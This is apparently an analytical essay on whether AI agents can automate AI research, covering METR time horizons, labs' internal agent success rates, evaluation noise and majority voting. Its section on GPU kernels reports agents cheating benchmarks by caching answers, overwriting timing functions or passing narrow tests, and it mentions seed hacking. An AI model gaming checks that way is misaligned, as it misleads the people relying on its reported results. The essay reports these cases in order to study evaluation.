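METR released its next version on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as tasks that are more open-ended. The models did worse than people on the new tasks that depend on judgment.

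The length of the tasks AI systems can complete kept growing exponentially where a program can score the result. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of feasible tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time) at the end of 2026 had been 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

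Doubling every 3.6 months (about 110 days) means growing tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time in METR's first paper. This faster growth had already appeared on the January suite, where the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The choice of tasks also affects these figures. On the old suite, METR had measured 165 and 109 days for the same two periods, and it thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

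### How far to trust the hours

METR's curve is based on the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the data. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. For the 26 models and 228 tasks they studied, difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose, so gains in horizon were much easier to achieve within that range.

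On all 12 measures, their estimates predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than a METR-style curve did. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, whose estimates sometimes fell outside METR's confidence intervals. Those models are old, so the correction provides little information about current ones.

Unexpectedly, a plot of each model's estimated ability, rescaled but not converted into minutes, was almost identical to METR's chart. It matched the chart more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's method may therefore be measuring general ability and labelling it in hours, in which case the trend could be real even where the hours are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the relation between time and difficulty may not stay the same past 30 hours, the length of their longest tasks, which is shorter than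 a working week.

A second re-analysis looked at errors in the human times. METR's fit treats each of them as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for the small number of people who attempted each task, for attempts that failed and for tasks that no human completed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable:

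- Including the uncertainty in human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%.
- Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because the average time of those who succeed understates how long a hard task takes.
- A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down.

The last of these would have only a modest effect on forecasts. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace it would move the date of any milestone by a little over four months. A change in the doubling time would matter more, and ErnestScribbler describes a bias that could cause one, though the public data can't be used to test for it. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times understate the length of the long tasks, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

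Neither re-analysis addresses whether the tasks resemble research. Nguyen and Fithian assume for the sake of argument that they do, but point to cases where the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. METR found a low correlation between the two on questions about videos, and Mertens and colleagues, whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

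### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) measures how the company's researchers use agents, and estimates how often an agent completes a delegated research task without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

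Researchers delegated different tasks in October than in March, so the improvement could reflect better models, better choices about what to delegate, or both. But if people give stronger agents harder work, the success rate at a given task length will understate how much the agents have improved.

The averages also combine very different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex inference-coding tasks, which involve writing the software that runs a trained model. The evaluation hypothesis would suggest better results on the coding tasks, because much inference code is easy to test. The new version should give the same outputs as the old one and run faster, whereas a check on a training run can involve interpreting an odd-looking graph. The coding tasks may be longer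 or harder, but being able to run a test evidently doesn't guarantee success.

Researchers use agents heavily despite these failure rates. In October the median use per researcher was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. A researcher running four agents can tolerate discarding half of the attempts if the bad ones are quick to recognize. In OpenAI's interviews, researchers complained about "AI slop" and criticized the agents' research judgment, which suggests that bad attempts often take time to recognize.

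OpenAI announced an automated research intern in September. If the success rate on half-day tasks a month later was 35%, the system can probably do some multi-day tasks, as OpenAI said, but it cannot be relied on to do any particular one.

Anthropic instead reports the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, with tasks weighted by human working time. Claude supplied some of the ratings. This share can't be converted into a success rate, so nobody can yet compare the two companies directly.

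Google has also begun to publish internal figures, in the model card (the document that accompanies a release) for Gemini 4 Argon. The most detailed comparison so far between benchmark horizons and laboratory work includes these figures.

### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the 80% horizons implied by benchmarks with those implied by the companies' own data. METR had not published horizons for many of the newest models, so Naam estimated theirs from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. For the same models, the benchmark-derived horizon was 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. For the best model available on 1 September, the index gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply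 internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The table below uses METR's logistic curve, fitted to the two rates for each month, with each range of task lengths represented by its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

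| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are rough, because they come from a curve through only two points, extended to tasks a tenth as long as those it is based on. But the result is close to Naam's 12 minutes. Both the growth rate and the size of the gap depend heavily on the success rate chosen. The implied horizon at 80% grew by only about 30% in seven months, while at 50% it doubled about every five months, which is not far from METR's pace. A 40-hour working week is about 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table, which is a large ratio but well below 133.

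One of the three objections Naam's essay answers is that the index may not be the right measure. The conversion is loose, and 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate is far beyond anything the January suite could confirm. But the gap does not depend on the index, because METR's own update leads to a similar conclusion. If GPT-6 Astra's working week is a 50% horizon and β is near 1, its 80% horizon is about 10 hours, or some 50 times Naam's figure for OpenAI.

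Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case a forecast for the best model anywhere should not be compared with results inside OpenAI or Google. Naam's two sets of ratios differ because only one matches the models. Matching them lowers the ratios from 133 to 33 and from 177 to 41, and the lower ratios are fairer. Anthropic has not released comparable data.

The third objection, that some delegated tasks are impossible, is a serious one. Researchers give agents ideas that turn out not to work, requests that depend on missing data and tasks that they later abandon. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If a fifth of delegated tasks at every length would fail whatever the agent did, no agent could exceed 80% on the whole set, and every agent's 80% horizon would be close to zero. Under that assumption, refitting the curve to the remaining four fifths gives an 80%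 horizon of 19 minutes in March and 44 minutes in October. The horizon on possible tasks would then have more than doubled, and the slow growth that Naam reports would be largely an effect of the 80% ceiling.

A fifth is only an illustration, and the corrected horizon would still be 44 minutes, far below 10 hours. But it shows that small changes in what counts as a fair task can multiply an 80% horizon measured on real work.

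Researchers' choices about what to delegate also distort the success rate, and this distortion is harder to correct because its direction is unknown. Researchers avoid giving agents tasks they expect the agents to fail, which raises the rate, but they also do the easiest tasks themselves when that takes less time than explaining them, which lowers it.

### Unreliability, messier tasks or stricter judges

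Some of the gap may come from how task length is measured. METR measures how long a task would take a capable newcomer, while a researcher who says that a task would take two hours presumably means two hours for someone who knows the code. If a newcomer would need five times as long, OpenAI's implied 50% horizon of 2.2 hours becomes 11 hours on METR's scale. The agent is also a newcomer in some ways, since it starts each task without knowledge from years of conversations and past failures.

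Messiness probably accounts for more of the difference. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, which involves other people and success criteria that no program can score, and its original paper found that agents did worse on its messier tasks. METR also expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If so, Naam's ratios are consistent with METR's measurements but contradict forecasts that apply a horizon measured on clean software tasks to research in general. Redwood Research, by contrast, estimates that horizons on easily checked software work are about 20 times longer than METR's. Together with Naam's ratios, this estimate suggests that the kind of task matters at least as much as its length.

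When METR gave Mythos 5 a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which success metrics to focus on and which information to prioritize. On difficult tasks with a clear criterion, it still sometimes misread nuanced instructions. METR concluded in June that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

Measured performance also depends on who or what grades the work. An automatic test checks only what its writer thought to check, while a colleague also notices missing documentation, duplicated code and a solution to the wrong problem. In follow-up work to its 2025 paper, METR found that agents' performance "drops substantially" when people grade the work as a whole instead of relying on an algorithm. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports a similar result for SWE-bench,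 a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software. Human maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests, because the code was poor or broke a project's conventions.

Stricter judging could account for a large part of the difference. On METR's curve with β = 1, an agent with a 40-hour horizon succeeds on 93% of tasks that take 2.8 hours. If reviewers rejected half of those successes, the success rate would fall to 47%, close to the 46% OpenAI reports. For tasks of 5.7 hours, the same calculation gives 44%, while OpenAI reports 35%. The close match on the shorter tasks is partly luck, since the rejection rate comes from other tasks and probably from weaker models. But the calculation shows that an agent with a 40-hour horizon by one standard can fail half of its half-day tasks by a stricter one, even if its work is no worse. The lower reported rate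 on the longer tasks suggests that length, or something that goes with it, also matters.

Epoch AI staff gave six models work from their organization, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A leading score on the index is therefore weak evidence that a model's work would satisfy the people who asked for it.

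The evaluation hypothesis concerns work whose quality is hard to determine, so low grades from a strict judge don't automatically support it. A maintainer who rejects a change for breaking the project's conventions, for example, can judge it easily. If the maintainer could write those conventions down as tests, developers could train agents to follow them, and this part of the gap would close quickly. The part that comes from choosing the wrong metric or pursuing a weak idea would close more slowly, because nobody can write tests for those mistakes in advance.

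OpenAI's figures give some indication of how much of the failure can still be attributed to unreliability in the strict sense, meaning slips that accumulate as tasks get longer. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would fall to 21% on the longer ones, which take about twice as long, but the reported rate was 35%. For the March figures, the expected fall was from 23% to 5%, and the reported rate was 13%. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could also make the success rate fall more slowly, so this evidence is only suggestive.

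Short tasks would distinguish the explanations better. If an agent succeeded on 46% of 2.8-hour tasks and failed only through a constant risk of slips, it would succeed on about 87% of half-hour tasks and have an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes. An agent with a week-long horizon whose reviewers rejected half of its successes would succeed on about 49% of half-hour tasks and would not reach 80% on tasks of any length. Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 12 minutes for OpenAI, which falls between the two. If that estimate is right, agents fail at short research tasks more often than accumulated slips alone would cause, but less often than they would if strict reviewing were the only cause.

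## Why research results are hard to evaluate

A program can check some research results in seconds, while others take years to prove right or wrong. If the evaluation hypothesis is correct, people are still needed in AI research mainly because so much of it is hard to check. How hard a result is to check depends on several separate properties, and results in AI research range from very easy to very hard.

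### What makes a result easy to check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many can be checked at once, the check closely tracks the quality of the solution, and it ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

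A check on research can fail to track quality for three reasons. It can be noisy, so that repeating it gives different results. It can be easy to game, so that work scores well by exploiting the measurement. Or it can be precise and hard to game but measure something far from what researchers want to know. Repeating an experiment averages out noise, but it doesn't fix the other two problems.

Checking can be easy even without clear criteria. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks, on which experts reliably agree about the right answer, from "fuzzy" tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree. People judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as whether a picture shows a bus. Fuzzy tasks are hard to check when human judgment is systematically flawed, because asking more people won't correct an error they all share.

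The table gives rough grades to four kinds of result.

| Result | Agreed measure | Time and cost of a check | Noise | Ease of gaming | Closeness to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faster GPU kernel | Yes | Seconds or minutes on one chip | Low | High, but cheap to repair | Close |
| Lower training loss at fixed compute | Yes | Hours to weeks of training | Moderate | Moderate | Fairly close |
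| A small-scale trick that should help a much larger model | Yes, but only at full scale | Cheap on small models, very expensive on the large one | Moderate on small models | Moderate | Far, until someone trains the large model |
| The choice of a research direction | No | Months or years | High | High | Far |

A GPU kernel is a low-level program that performs an operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a graphics chip. A tester checks a kernel by comparing its output with that of a reference program and timing it. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a kernel benchmark, keeps timing noise low by using three trials of 50 timed runs each. But some agents cheated by storing the answer during the correctness check and returning it during the timing, and others overwrote the timing functions.

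In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in KernelBench, an older set of 250 kernel-writing tasks. Its standard test used only inputs between 0 and 1, so when the task was to replace negative numbers with zero, GPT-5.5 passed with a kernel that returned its input unchanged. That kernel appeared to run 374 times faster. The test also compared kernels with a version of PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, that had a widely used acceleration setting turned off. When they turned the setting on and added more varied inputs, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, meaning its kernels were slower on average than PyTorch's. Even an easy check can be badly wrong, though fixing this one took only a changed setting and three more sets of inputs.

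Researchers agree on how to compute training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, but it is hard to compare training methods fairly. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's weights during training. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW, the standard one. But tuning one setting in a recipe many of those papers used could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. Many of the claimed gains came from comparing well-tuned new optimizers with a badly tuned AdamW.

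A trick that works on small models may not help large ones. In the same tests, the advantage of the best optimizers shrank from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. But Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found a steady advantage of nearly 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they adjusted the settings correctly for each size. With the wrong adjustment, the advantage quickly vanished. Two careful groups reached different conclusions about nearly the same question, and both used models far smaller than those the leading companies train.

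Small-scale tests can also understate how much a method helps. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. They estimate that at 2023 compute budgets, the switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350. Someone who tested only very small models would have seen a useful improvement but could have missed how important it was. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might do harm at small scale but help at large scale, so researchers who relied on small tests would reject them.

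There is no agreed measure of whether a research direction is a good choice. *Boundlessness Overtaking Benchmarks*, a blog post about judging AI-generated science, observes that experts disagree most about the most innovative papers and that "often only time will tell". Even the eventual outcome is a noisy measure. A direction may fail because it was a bad idea, because the people pursuing it made mistakes or because they ran out of money, and nobody can go back and test a different choice under the same conditions.

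### Why noise makes evaluation expensive

Two training runs with the same method rarely get the same score, because they start from different random weights and see the data in a different order. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, the groups differed significantly, as if they had come from different algorithms.

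Anyone comparing two methods therefore has to run each of them several times. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how the number of runs determines the risk of a wrong conclusion. Suppose that the scores of both methods vary with standard deviation s, and that a researcher wants to detect a true difference d. With n runs of each method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). A common standard allows a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist and requires an 80% chance of detecting one that does. To meet it, d must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 to limit false alarms, plus 0.84 to limit misses):

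d = 2.8 × s × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs needed per method:

n ≈ 16s²/d²

If scores vary by 0.3 points between runs and the true difference between methods is 0.1, the researcher needs 144 runs per method, or 288 in all. At $1,000 a run, testing whether an idea improves the score by 0.1 points would cost $288,000. A gain half as large would need four times as many runs. With the same noise, a 0.5-point gain from filtering out near-duplicate pages would take only six or seven runs per method.

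Using too few repetitions leads to frequent mistakes. With five runs of each method and a true difference of 0.1 points, the worse method would come out ahead about 30% of the time. Testing many ideas makes this worse, and agents can easily test many. If an agent tests 20 useless changes with one run each, the best will on average score 0.56 points above the true baseline, more than five times the 0.1-point gain it was looking for.

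Public competitions have had to guard against lucky results. In *modded nanogpt*, contestants compete to train a small language model to a target loss as fast as possible, and must submit enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that their average loss meets the target. Prime Intellect, which has run agents on the competition, describes a similar rule for the optimizer track as a defence against "seed hacking", or winning with a lucky run.

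Researchers need fewer runs if they pair them. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends giving both methods the same seeds and data splits, so that some of the random variation cancels out. If paired scores have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes n ≈ 16s²(1 − ρ)/d², and a correlation of 0.75 cuts the 144 runs to 36. Pairing helps more in some experiments than in others. According to *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a seed fixes the random numbers but doesn't guarantee the same result, and exact repeatability on GPUs is often impractical. It recommends a pilot of about ten seeds to measure the noise before deciding how many runs to do.

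Researchers may also try to save compute by repeating only the part of an experiment that uses little of it, such as training one large model once and then repeating the short final stage of training many times. According to *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026), this answers a narrower question, because a fair comparison has to repeat every random stage that the compared methods would rerun. A fair test of a new method for the main training therefore has to repeat that stage too, even though it uses the most compute.

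Researchers can usually afford so many repetitions only by using small models. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the model, a model a tenth of the size costs about a hundredth as much to train, so 288 small runs cost about as much as three large ones. The small runs give a precise result, but it may not hold for large models. A researcher with a fixed budget has to accept either that risk or the noisier results of a few large runs.

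### Training, selection and review

Besides affecting agents in training and at work, hard evaluation takes up the limited time of the people who review their output.

Reinforcement learning requires grading a very large number of attempts. If grading each one takes a week of computing, developers can't grade enough of them. People could grade on impression instead, but that trains the model to impress them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such training concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to notice. Training on a bad reward can therefore be worse than not training on one, because it makes the work harder to check.

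A research agent has to decide which of its results to keep. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that enter machine-learning competitions, where they improve a program using a practice score and the organizers then grade it on hidden data. Earlier experiments had shown that choosing the final entry by the hidden score would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points, because the agents had already written better programs than the ones they submitted. Hambardzumyan and colleagues then fixed the data splits and moved the scoring out of the agents' control. Performance kept improving with longer runs, and they concluded that the earlier decline in long runs had been caused by noise in the evaluation rather than memorization of the practice data.

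Human reviewers would be a bottleneck even if they never made a mistake. A reviewer who needs four hours to check a project and has 20 hours a week can check five a week, however many the agents produce. *Boundlessness Overtaking Benchmarks* describes Kosmos, an agent for sciences such as neuroscience and materials research. In a typical run, it wrote about 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers, which its developers equated to about four months of expert work. Scientists checked 102 claims from three of its reports and found support for 79% of them, but a reader can't tell which claims are unsupported without repeating the checks.

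The problems of rewarding agents in training and checking their later work can occur separately. Developers could train agents on finished studies with the results hidden, which would provide a reward in training but no way to check the agents' answers to new questions. If every result took an expert an hour to check, agents could learn from a graded sample while most of their output went unchecked.

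### The argument for the evaluation limit

The case that evaluation is the main obstacle needs four premises:

1. AI systems become good at a task to the extent that someone or something can check attempts at it.
2. AI research includes essential work that is hard to check.
3. Skill learned on checkable work carries over to that work too weakly to replace people.
4. People do the hard-to-check work better than agents, and faster progress on everything else can't make up for its absence.

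If all four are true, agents will take over the checkable parts of research, and human judgment will set the pace of the rest.

Wei's "verifier's law" states that how easily developers can train AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei adds that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, likewise considers verifiability the most useful feature for predicting which work AI will automate. Wei's main evidence is that AI systems have solved most popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to verify. This supports the claim that AI masters tasks that are easy to verify, but it is weak evidence about tasks that are hard to verify because, as Wei also notes, benchmarks that are hard to score rarely become popular. Tests of research agents have the same gap. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* points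 out that most of these tests measure improvement on a fixed, narrow metric.

The commenter on Redwood Research's post argued that agents complete very long software tasks partly because the work splits easily. If so, verifiability may also explain less of their success than it seems to.

In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they ask whether a metric improved. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was sound and what its result means, and they can test their interpretations with further experiments or mathematics. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue. Carlsmith believes that people evaluate normal science fairly well and conceptual research poorly. Because capabilities research relies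 largely on metrics and experiments, Carlsmith worries less about evaluating it than about evaluating alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues draw a similar contrast. On this account, difficulty with evaluation would hold back safety work more than capabilities work.

Redwood Research is less optimistic about the work inside AI companies. It estimates that most machine-learning research there requires either expensive tests or considerable judgment in choosing ideas, setting up experiments or interpreting results. The work that is cheap to check includes writing a fast version of a precisely specified experiment, building internal tools and improving prompts against a good benchmark. Confirming that an optimization to a full-scale training run did no harm, by contrast, requires an expensive experiment. Carlsmith and Redwood Research can both be right, because an experiment may be able to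 settle a question in principle but cost too much to run for every idea.

The argument depends on the premise that people do this work better. If detecting a small gain takes 288 runs, it takes that many whether a person or an agent designs the experiment. Noise and expense slow down both, so they can't by themselves explain why agents haven't replaced people. The explanation has to be that experienced researchers can often tell which ideas deserve those runs, and that agents can't do this as well. This skill is called research taste, and the claim that evaluation limits automated research is mostly a claim that taste is hard to train. According to a Redwood Research post, using expensive experiments more efficiently than top experts would require taste at least as good as theirs, which was at least several years away at the pace of progress in early 2026.

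Progress on checkable work might still compensate for slow progress on work that is hard to check. Redwood Research's post notes that much current progress seems to come from fairly uninspired research, so fast engineers with mediocre taste would speed it up considerably. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* predicts quick gains where results are verifiable, such as in the efficiency of AI systems, but doubts that these will lead to broad self-improvement. Neither source measures how much past progress came from each kind of work, so it remains unclear whether gains on checkable work would be enough.

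### Objections

Research ideas are often harder to check than to propose, though many other tasks are easier to check than to do. Wei contrasts a sudoku, which takes many attempts to solve but a minute to check, with a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose but which would take years to test for health effects. Similarly, changing an optimizer may take an afternoon, but Wen and colleagues had to tune eleven optimizers across several model sizes to find out which changes helped. Preparation can make checking easier, as when a programmer writes tests before the program. But the KernelBench tests worked only until models began exploiting them, so a check that is good enough for cooperative colleagues may not be good enough for a system trained to get high scores.

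A more serious objection is that human science advances even though people evaluate it badly. Bowkis and colleagues note that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. Physics recovered because later experiments exposed the mistake. Science can progress with unreliable judges as long as errors eventually cause problems that people notice, and research on AI capabilities seems to meet this condition. A worthless training trick will eventually fail to improve a model, and Carlsmith points out that a company can usually try again. In alignment research, however, a mistake might surface only after a dangerous system is in use.

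This objection shows that agents don't need perfect evaluation, but correcting errors by trial still takes time and compute, and agents may make more errors that need correcting. People also judge one another partly by motive. Carlsmith notes that a researcher can usually assume a colleague is trying to do good work, but evidence of an AI system's motives is harder to get. Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two scientists.

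The third objection is that skill may carry over from scored tasks to unscored ones. Carlsmith considers it possible that developers will automate hard-to-evaluate work by training models on clear metrics until they acquire general abilities. He found the models of early 2025 already better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, although philosophy has no answer key. But a year later, Redwood Research reported that models' taste transferred poorly between fields and was improving much more slowly than their general ability to act as agents. Both assessments are personal impressions. Researchers could test transfer directly with a design that Carlsmith describes. They would train a model on easy problems, measure how well it does on harder ones that people can still grade, and use the result to predict its performance on problems people can't grade.

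### When the test arrives months later

Some results are hard to evaluate only because the answer comes late. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes the common argument that even peer review often can't predict how much an idea will matter, and that the "only judge is time and impact in the real world". The post expresses scepticism about conclusions drawn from this, but the delay is real. A ten-second check allows 8,640 attempts in a row each day, each building on the last, while a six-month check allows two a year. Developers could run many slow tests at once, but each one uses compute, and an agent can't use what it learns from one test to design another that is already running.

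Early results can be misleading. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times towards the end of training, when the updates get smaller. Someone who stops both runs halfway through may therefore choose the optimizer that would have finished with the higher loss.

A delayed test also makes evaluation depend on reliability, because someone has to carry out months of work correctly for the result to be informative. Suppose an idea has an even chance of being good, a correctly executed test always gives the right answer, and any serious mistake in execution makes the idea look bad. If an agent executes the test correctly 90% of the time, a negative result lowers the chance that the idea is good from 50% to 9%. If the agent succeeds only half the time, the chance falls only to 33%. If the risk of failure is constant over time, the same agent would correctly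 execute a test twice as long only a quarter of the time, and a negative result would leave the chance at 43%, so the agent would have learned very little about the idea.

For questions of this kind, a more reliable agent is also a better evaluator, and what looks like poor research taste may partly result from having too few trustworthy outcomes to learn from. Developers could avoid part of the wait by training models to predict the results of completed studies that the models haven't seen. Carlsmith suggests a similar exercise for forecasting, using events that happened after a model's training data ends. But completed studies mainly cover ideas that researchers chose to pursue. To learn when researchers chose badly, a model would need to know how the ideas they rejected would have turned out, and there is much less evidence about those.

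## Catching errors and choosing among attempts

Reliability also depends on evaluation. An agent that makes many mistakes can still finish a long task if something catches them before later work builds on them. A laboratory can tolerate many failed runs if it can recognize the successful ones.

### Catching errors within a run

The compounding formula treats every error as fatal. Suppose instead that the agent, or some checker, catches and repairs a share c of the errors before they affect anything else. Only the rest do damage, so the effective error rate per step is e(1 − c), and the chance of completing n steps is

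P(success) = (1 − e(1 − c))^n

An agent that makes errors on 1% of steps and repairs none of those errors completes a 500-step task 0.7% of the time. If it repairs half its errors, it succeeds 8% of the time. Repairing 90% raises the success rate to 61%, and repairing 99% raises it to 95%. Repairing 90% of errors therefore helps as much as making the agent ten times more accurate, and is probably easier for many tasks.

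The formula can overstate the chance of success, because it assumes that any error might be caught. A checker may never recognize some kinds of error, especially if it is a copy of the model that did the work. If 5% of errors are of these kinds, c can't exceed 95%, and success on the 500-step task can't exceed 78%, however often the checker reviews the work.

### A million steps by vote

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) corrected nearly all of a model's errors without an outside checker. Their test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1), so a model that gets one move in a thousand wrong would make about a thousand mistakes.

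Their system, MAKER, used a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, for each move. The call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. MAKER kept asking for answers to the same step until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong answers agree with one another, the vote picks the right move with probability

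P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power n gives the chance of a perfect run. For p = 99.9%, that chance is practically zero without voting, 35% with k = 2 and 99.9% with k = 3. For p = 99%, k = 3 gives 34% and k = 4 gives 99%. The margin needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more voting. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3, and the system made every move correctly.

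Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If the chance of a right answer is below one half and the wrong answers agree, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Errors also have to be largely independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, it got no step wrong both times. In the full run, though, a few steps had much higher error rates for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds. The system discarded badly formatted answers and any longer than 750 tokens, since these often came from confused reasoning. With more lenient rules, more steps had two wrong answers in the first two votes.

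The steps also have to be small. If the model is 99% accurate on each move, almost no answer containing 1,000 moves would be entirely correct. According to the paper's cost formula, asking for 1,000 moves per call instead of one would therefore make the job more than 10,000 times as expensive.

Research rarely meets these conditions. In the puzzle, the strategy is known, the steps are defined in advance, and correct answers are identical, so a program can count votes. Asking a model ten times for the next experiment in a project might produce ten different proposals, several of them sensible. The most common answer may also be wrong. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of METR's tasks near its time horizon, so voting among those attempts could not have solved these tasks.

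Meyerson and colleagues accept most of this. They say that their experiment concerns only execution, not insight, by which they mean creating ideas and plans. Steps that require insight may have uncertainty that no amount of voting removes. They have also begun to let agents vote on how to divide a problem. The results on multiplying large numbers are promising, but that task also has a single exact answer.

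### Three very long proofs

Formal mathematics is a harder test, because agents have to find the steps as well as carry them out. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and a small program called its kernel checks every inference. In 2026 people used AI agents to write Lean proofs of three famous theorems, and each proof was millions of lines long.

The first was Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean over 11 days in August. They followed a published version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, and the only human mathematical input was occasional instructions about priorities.

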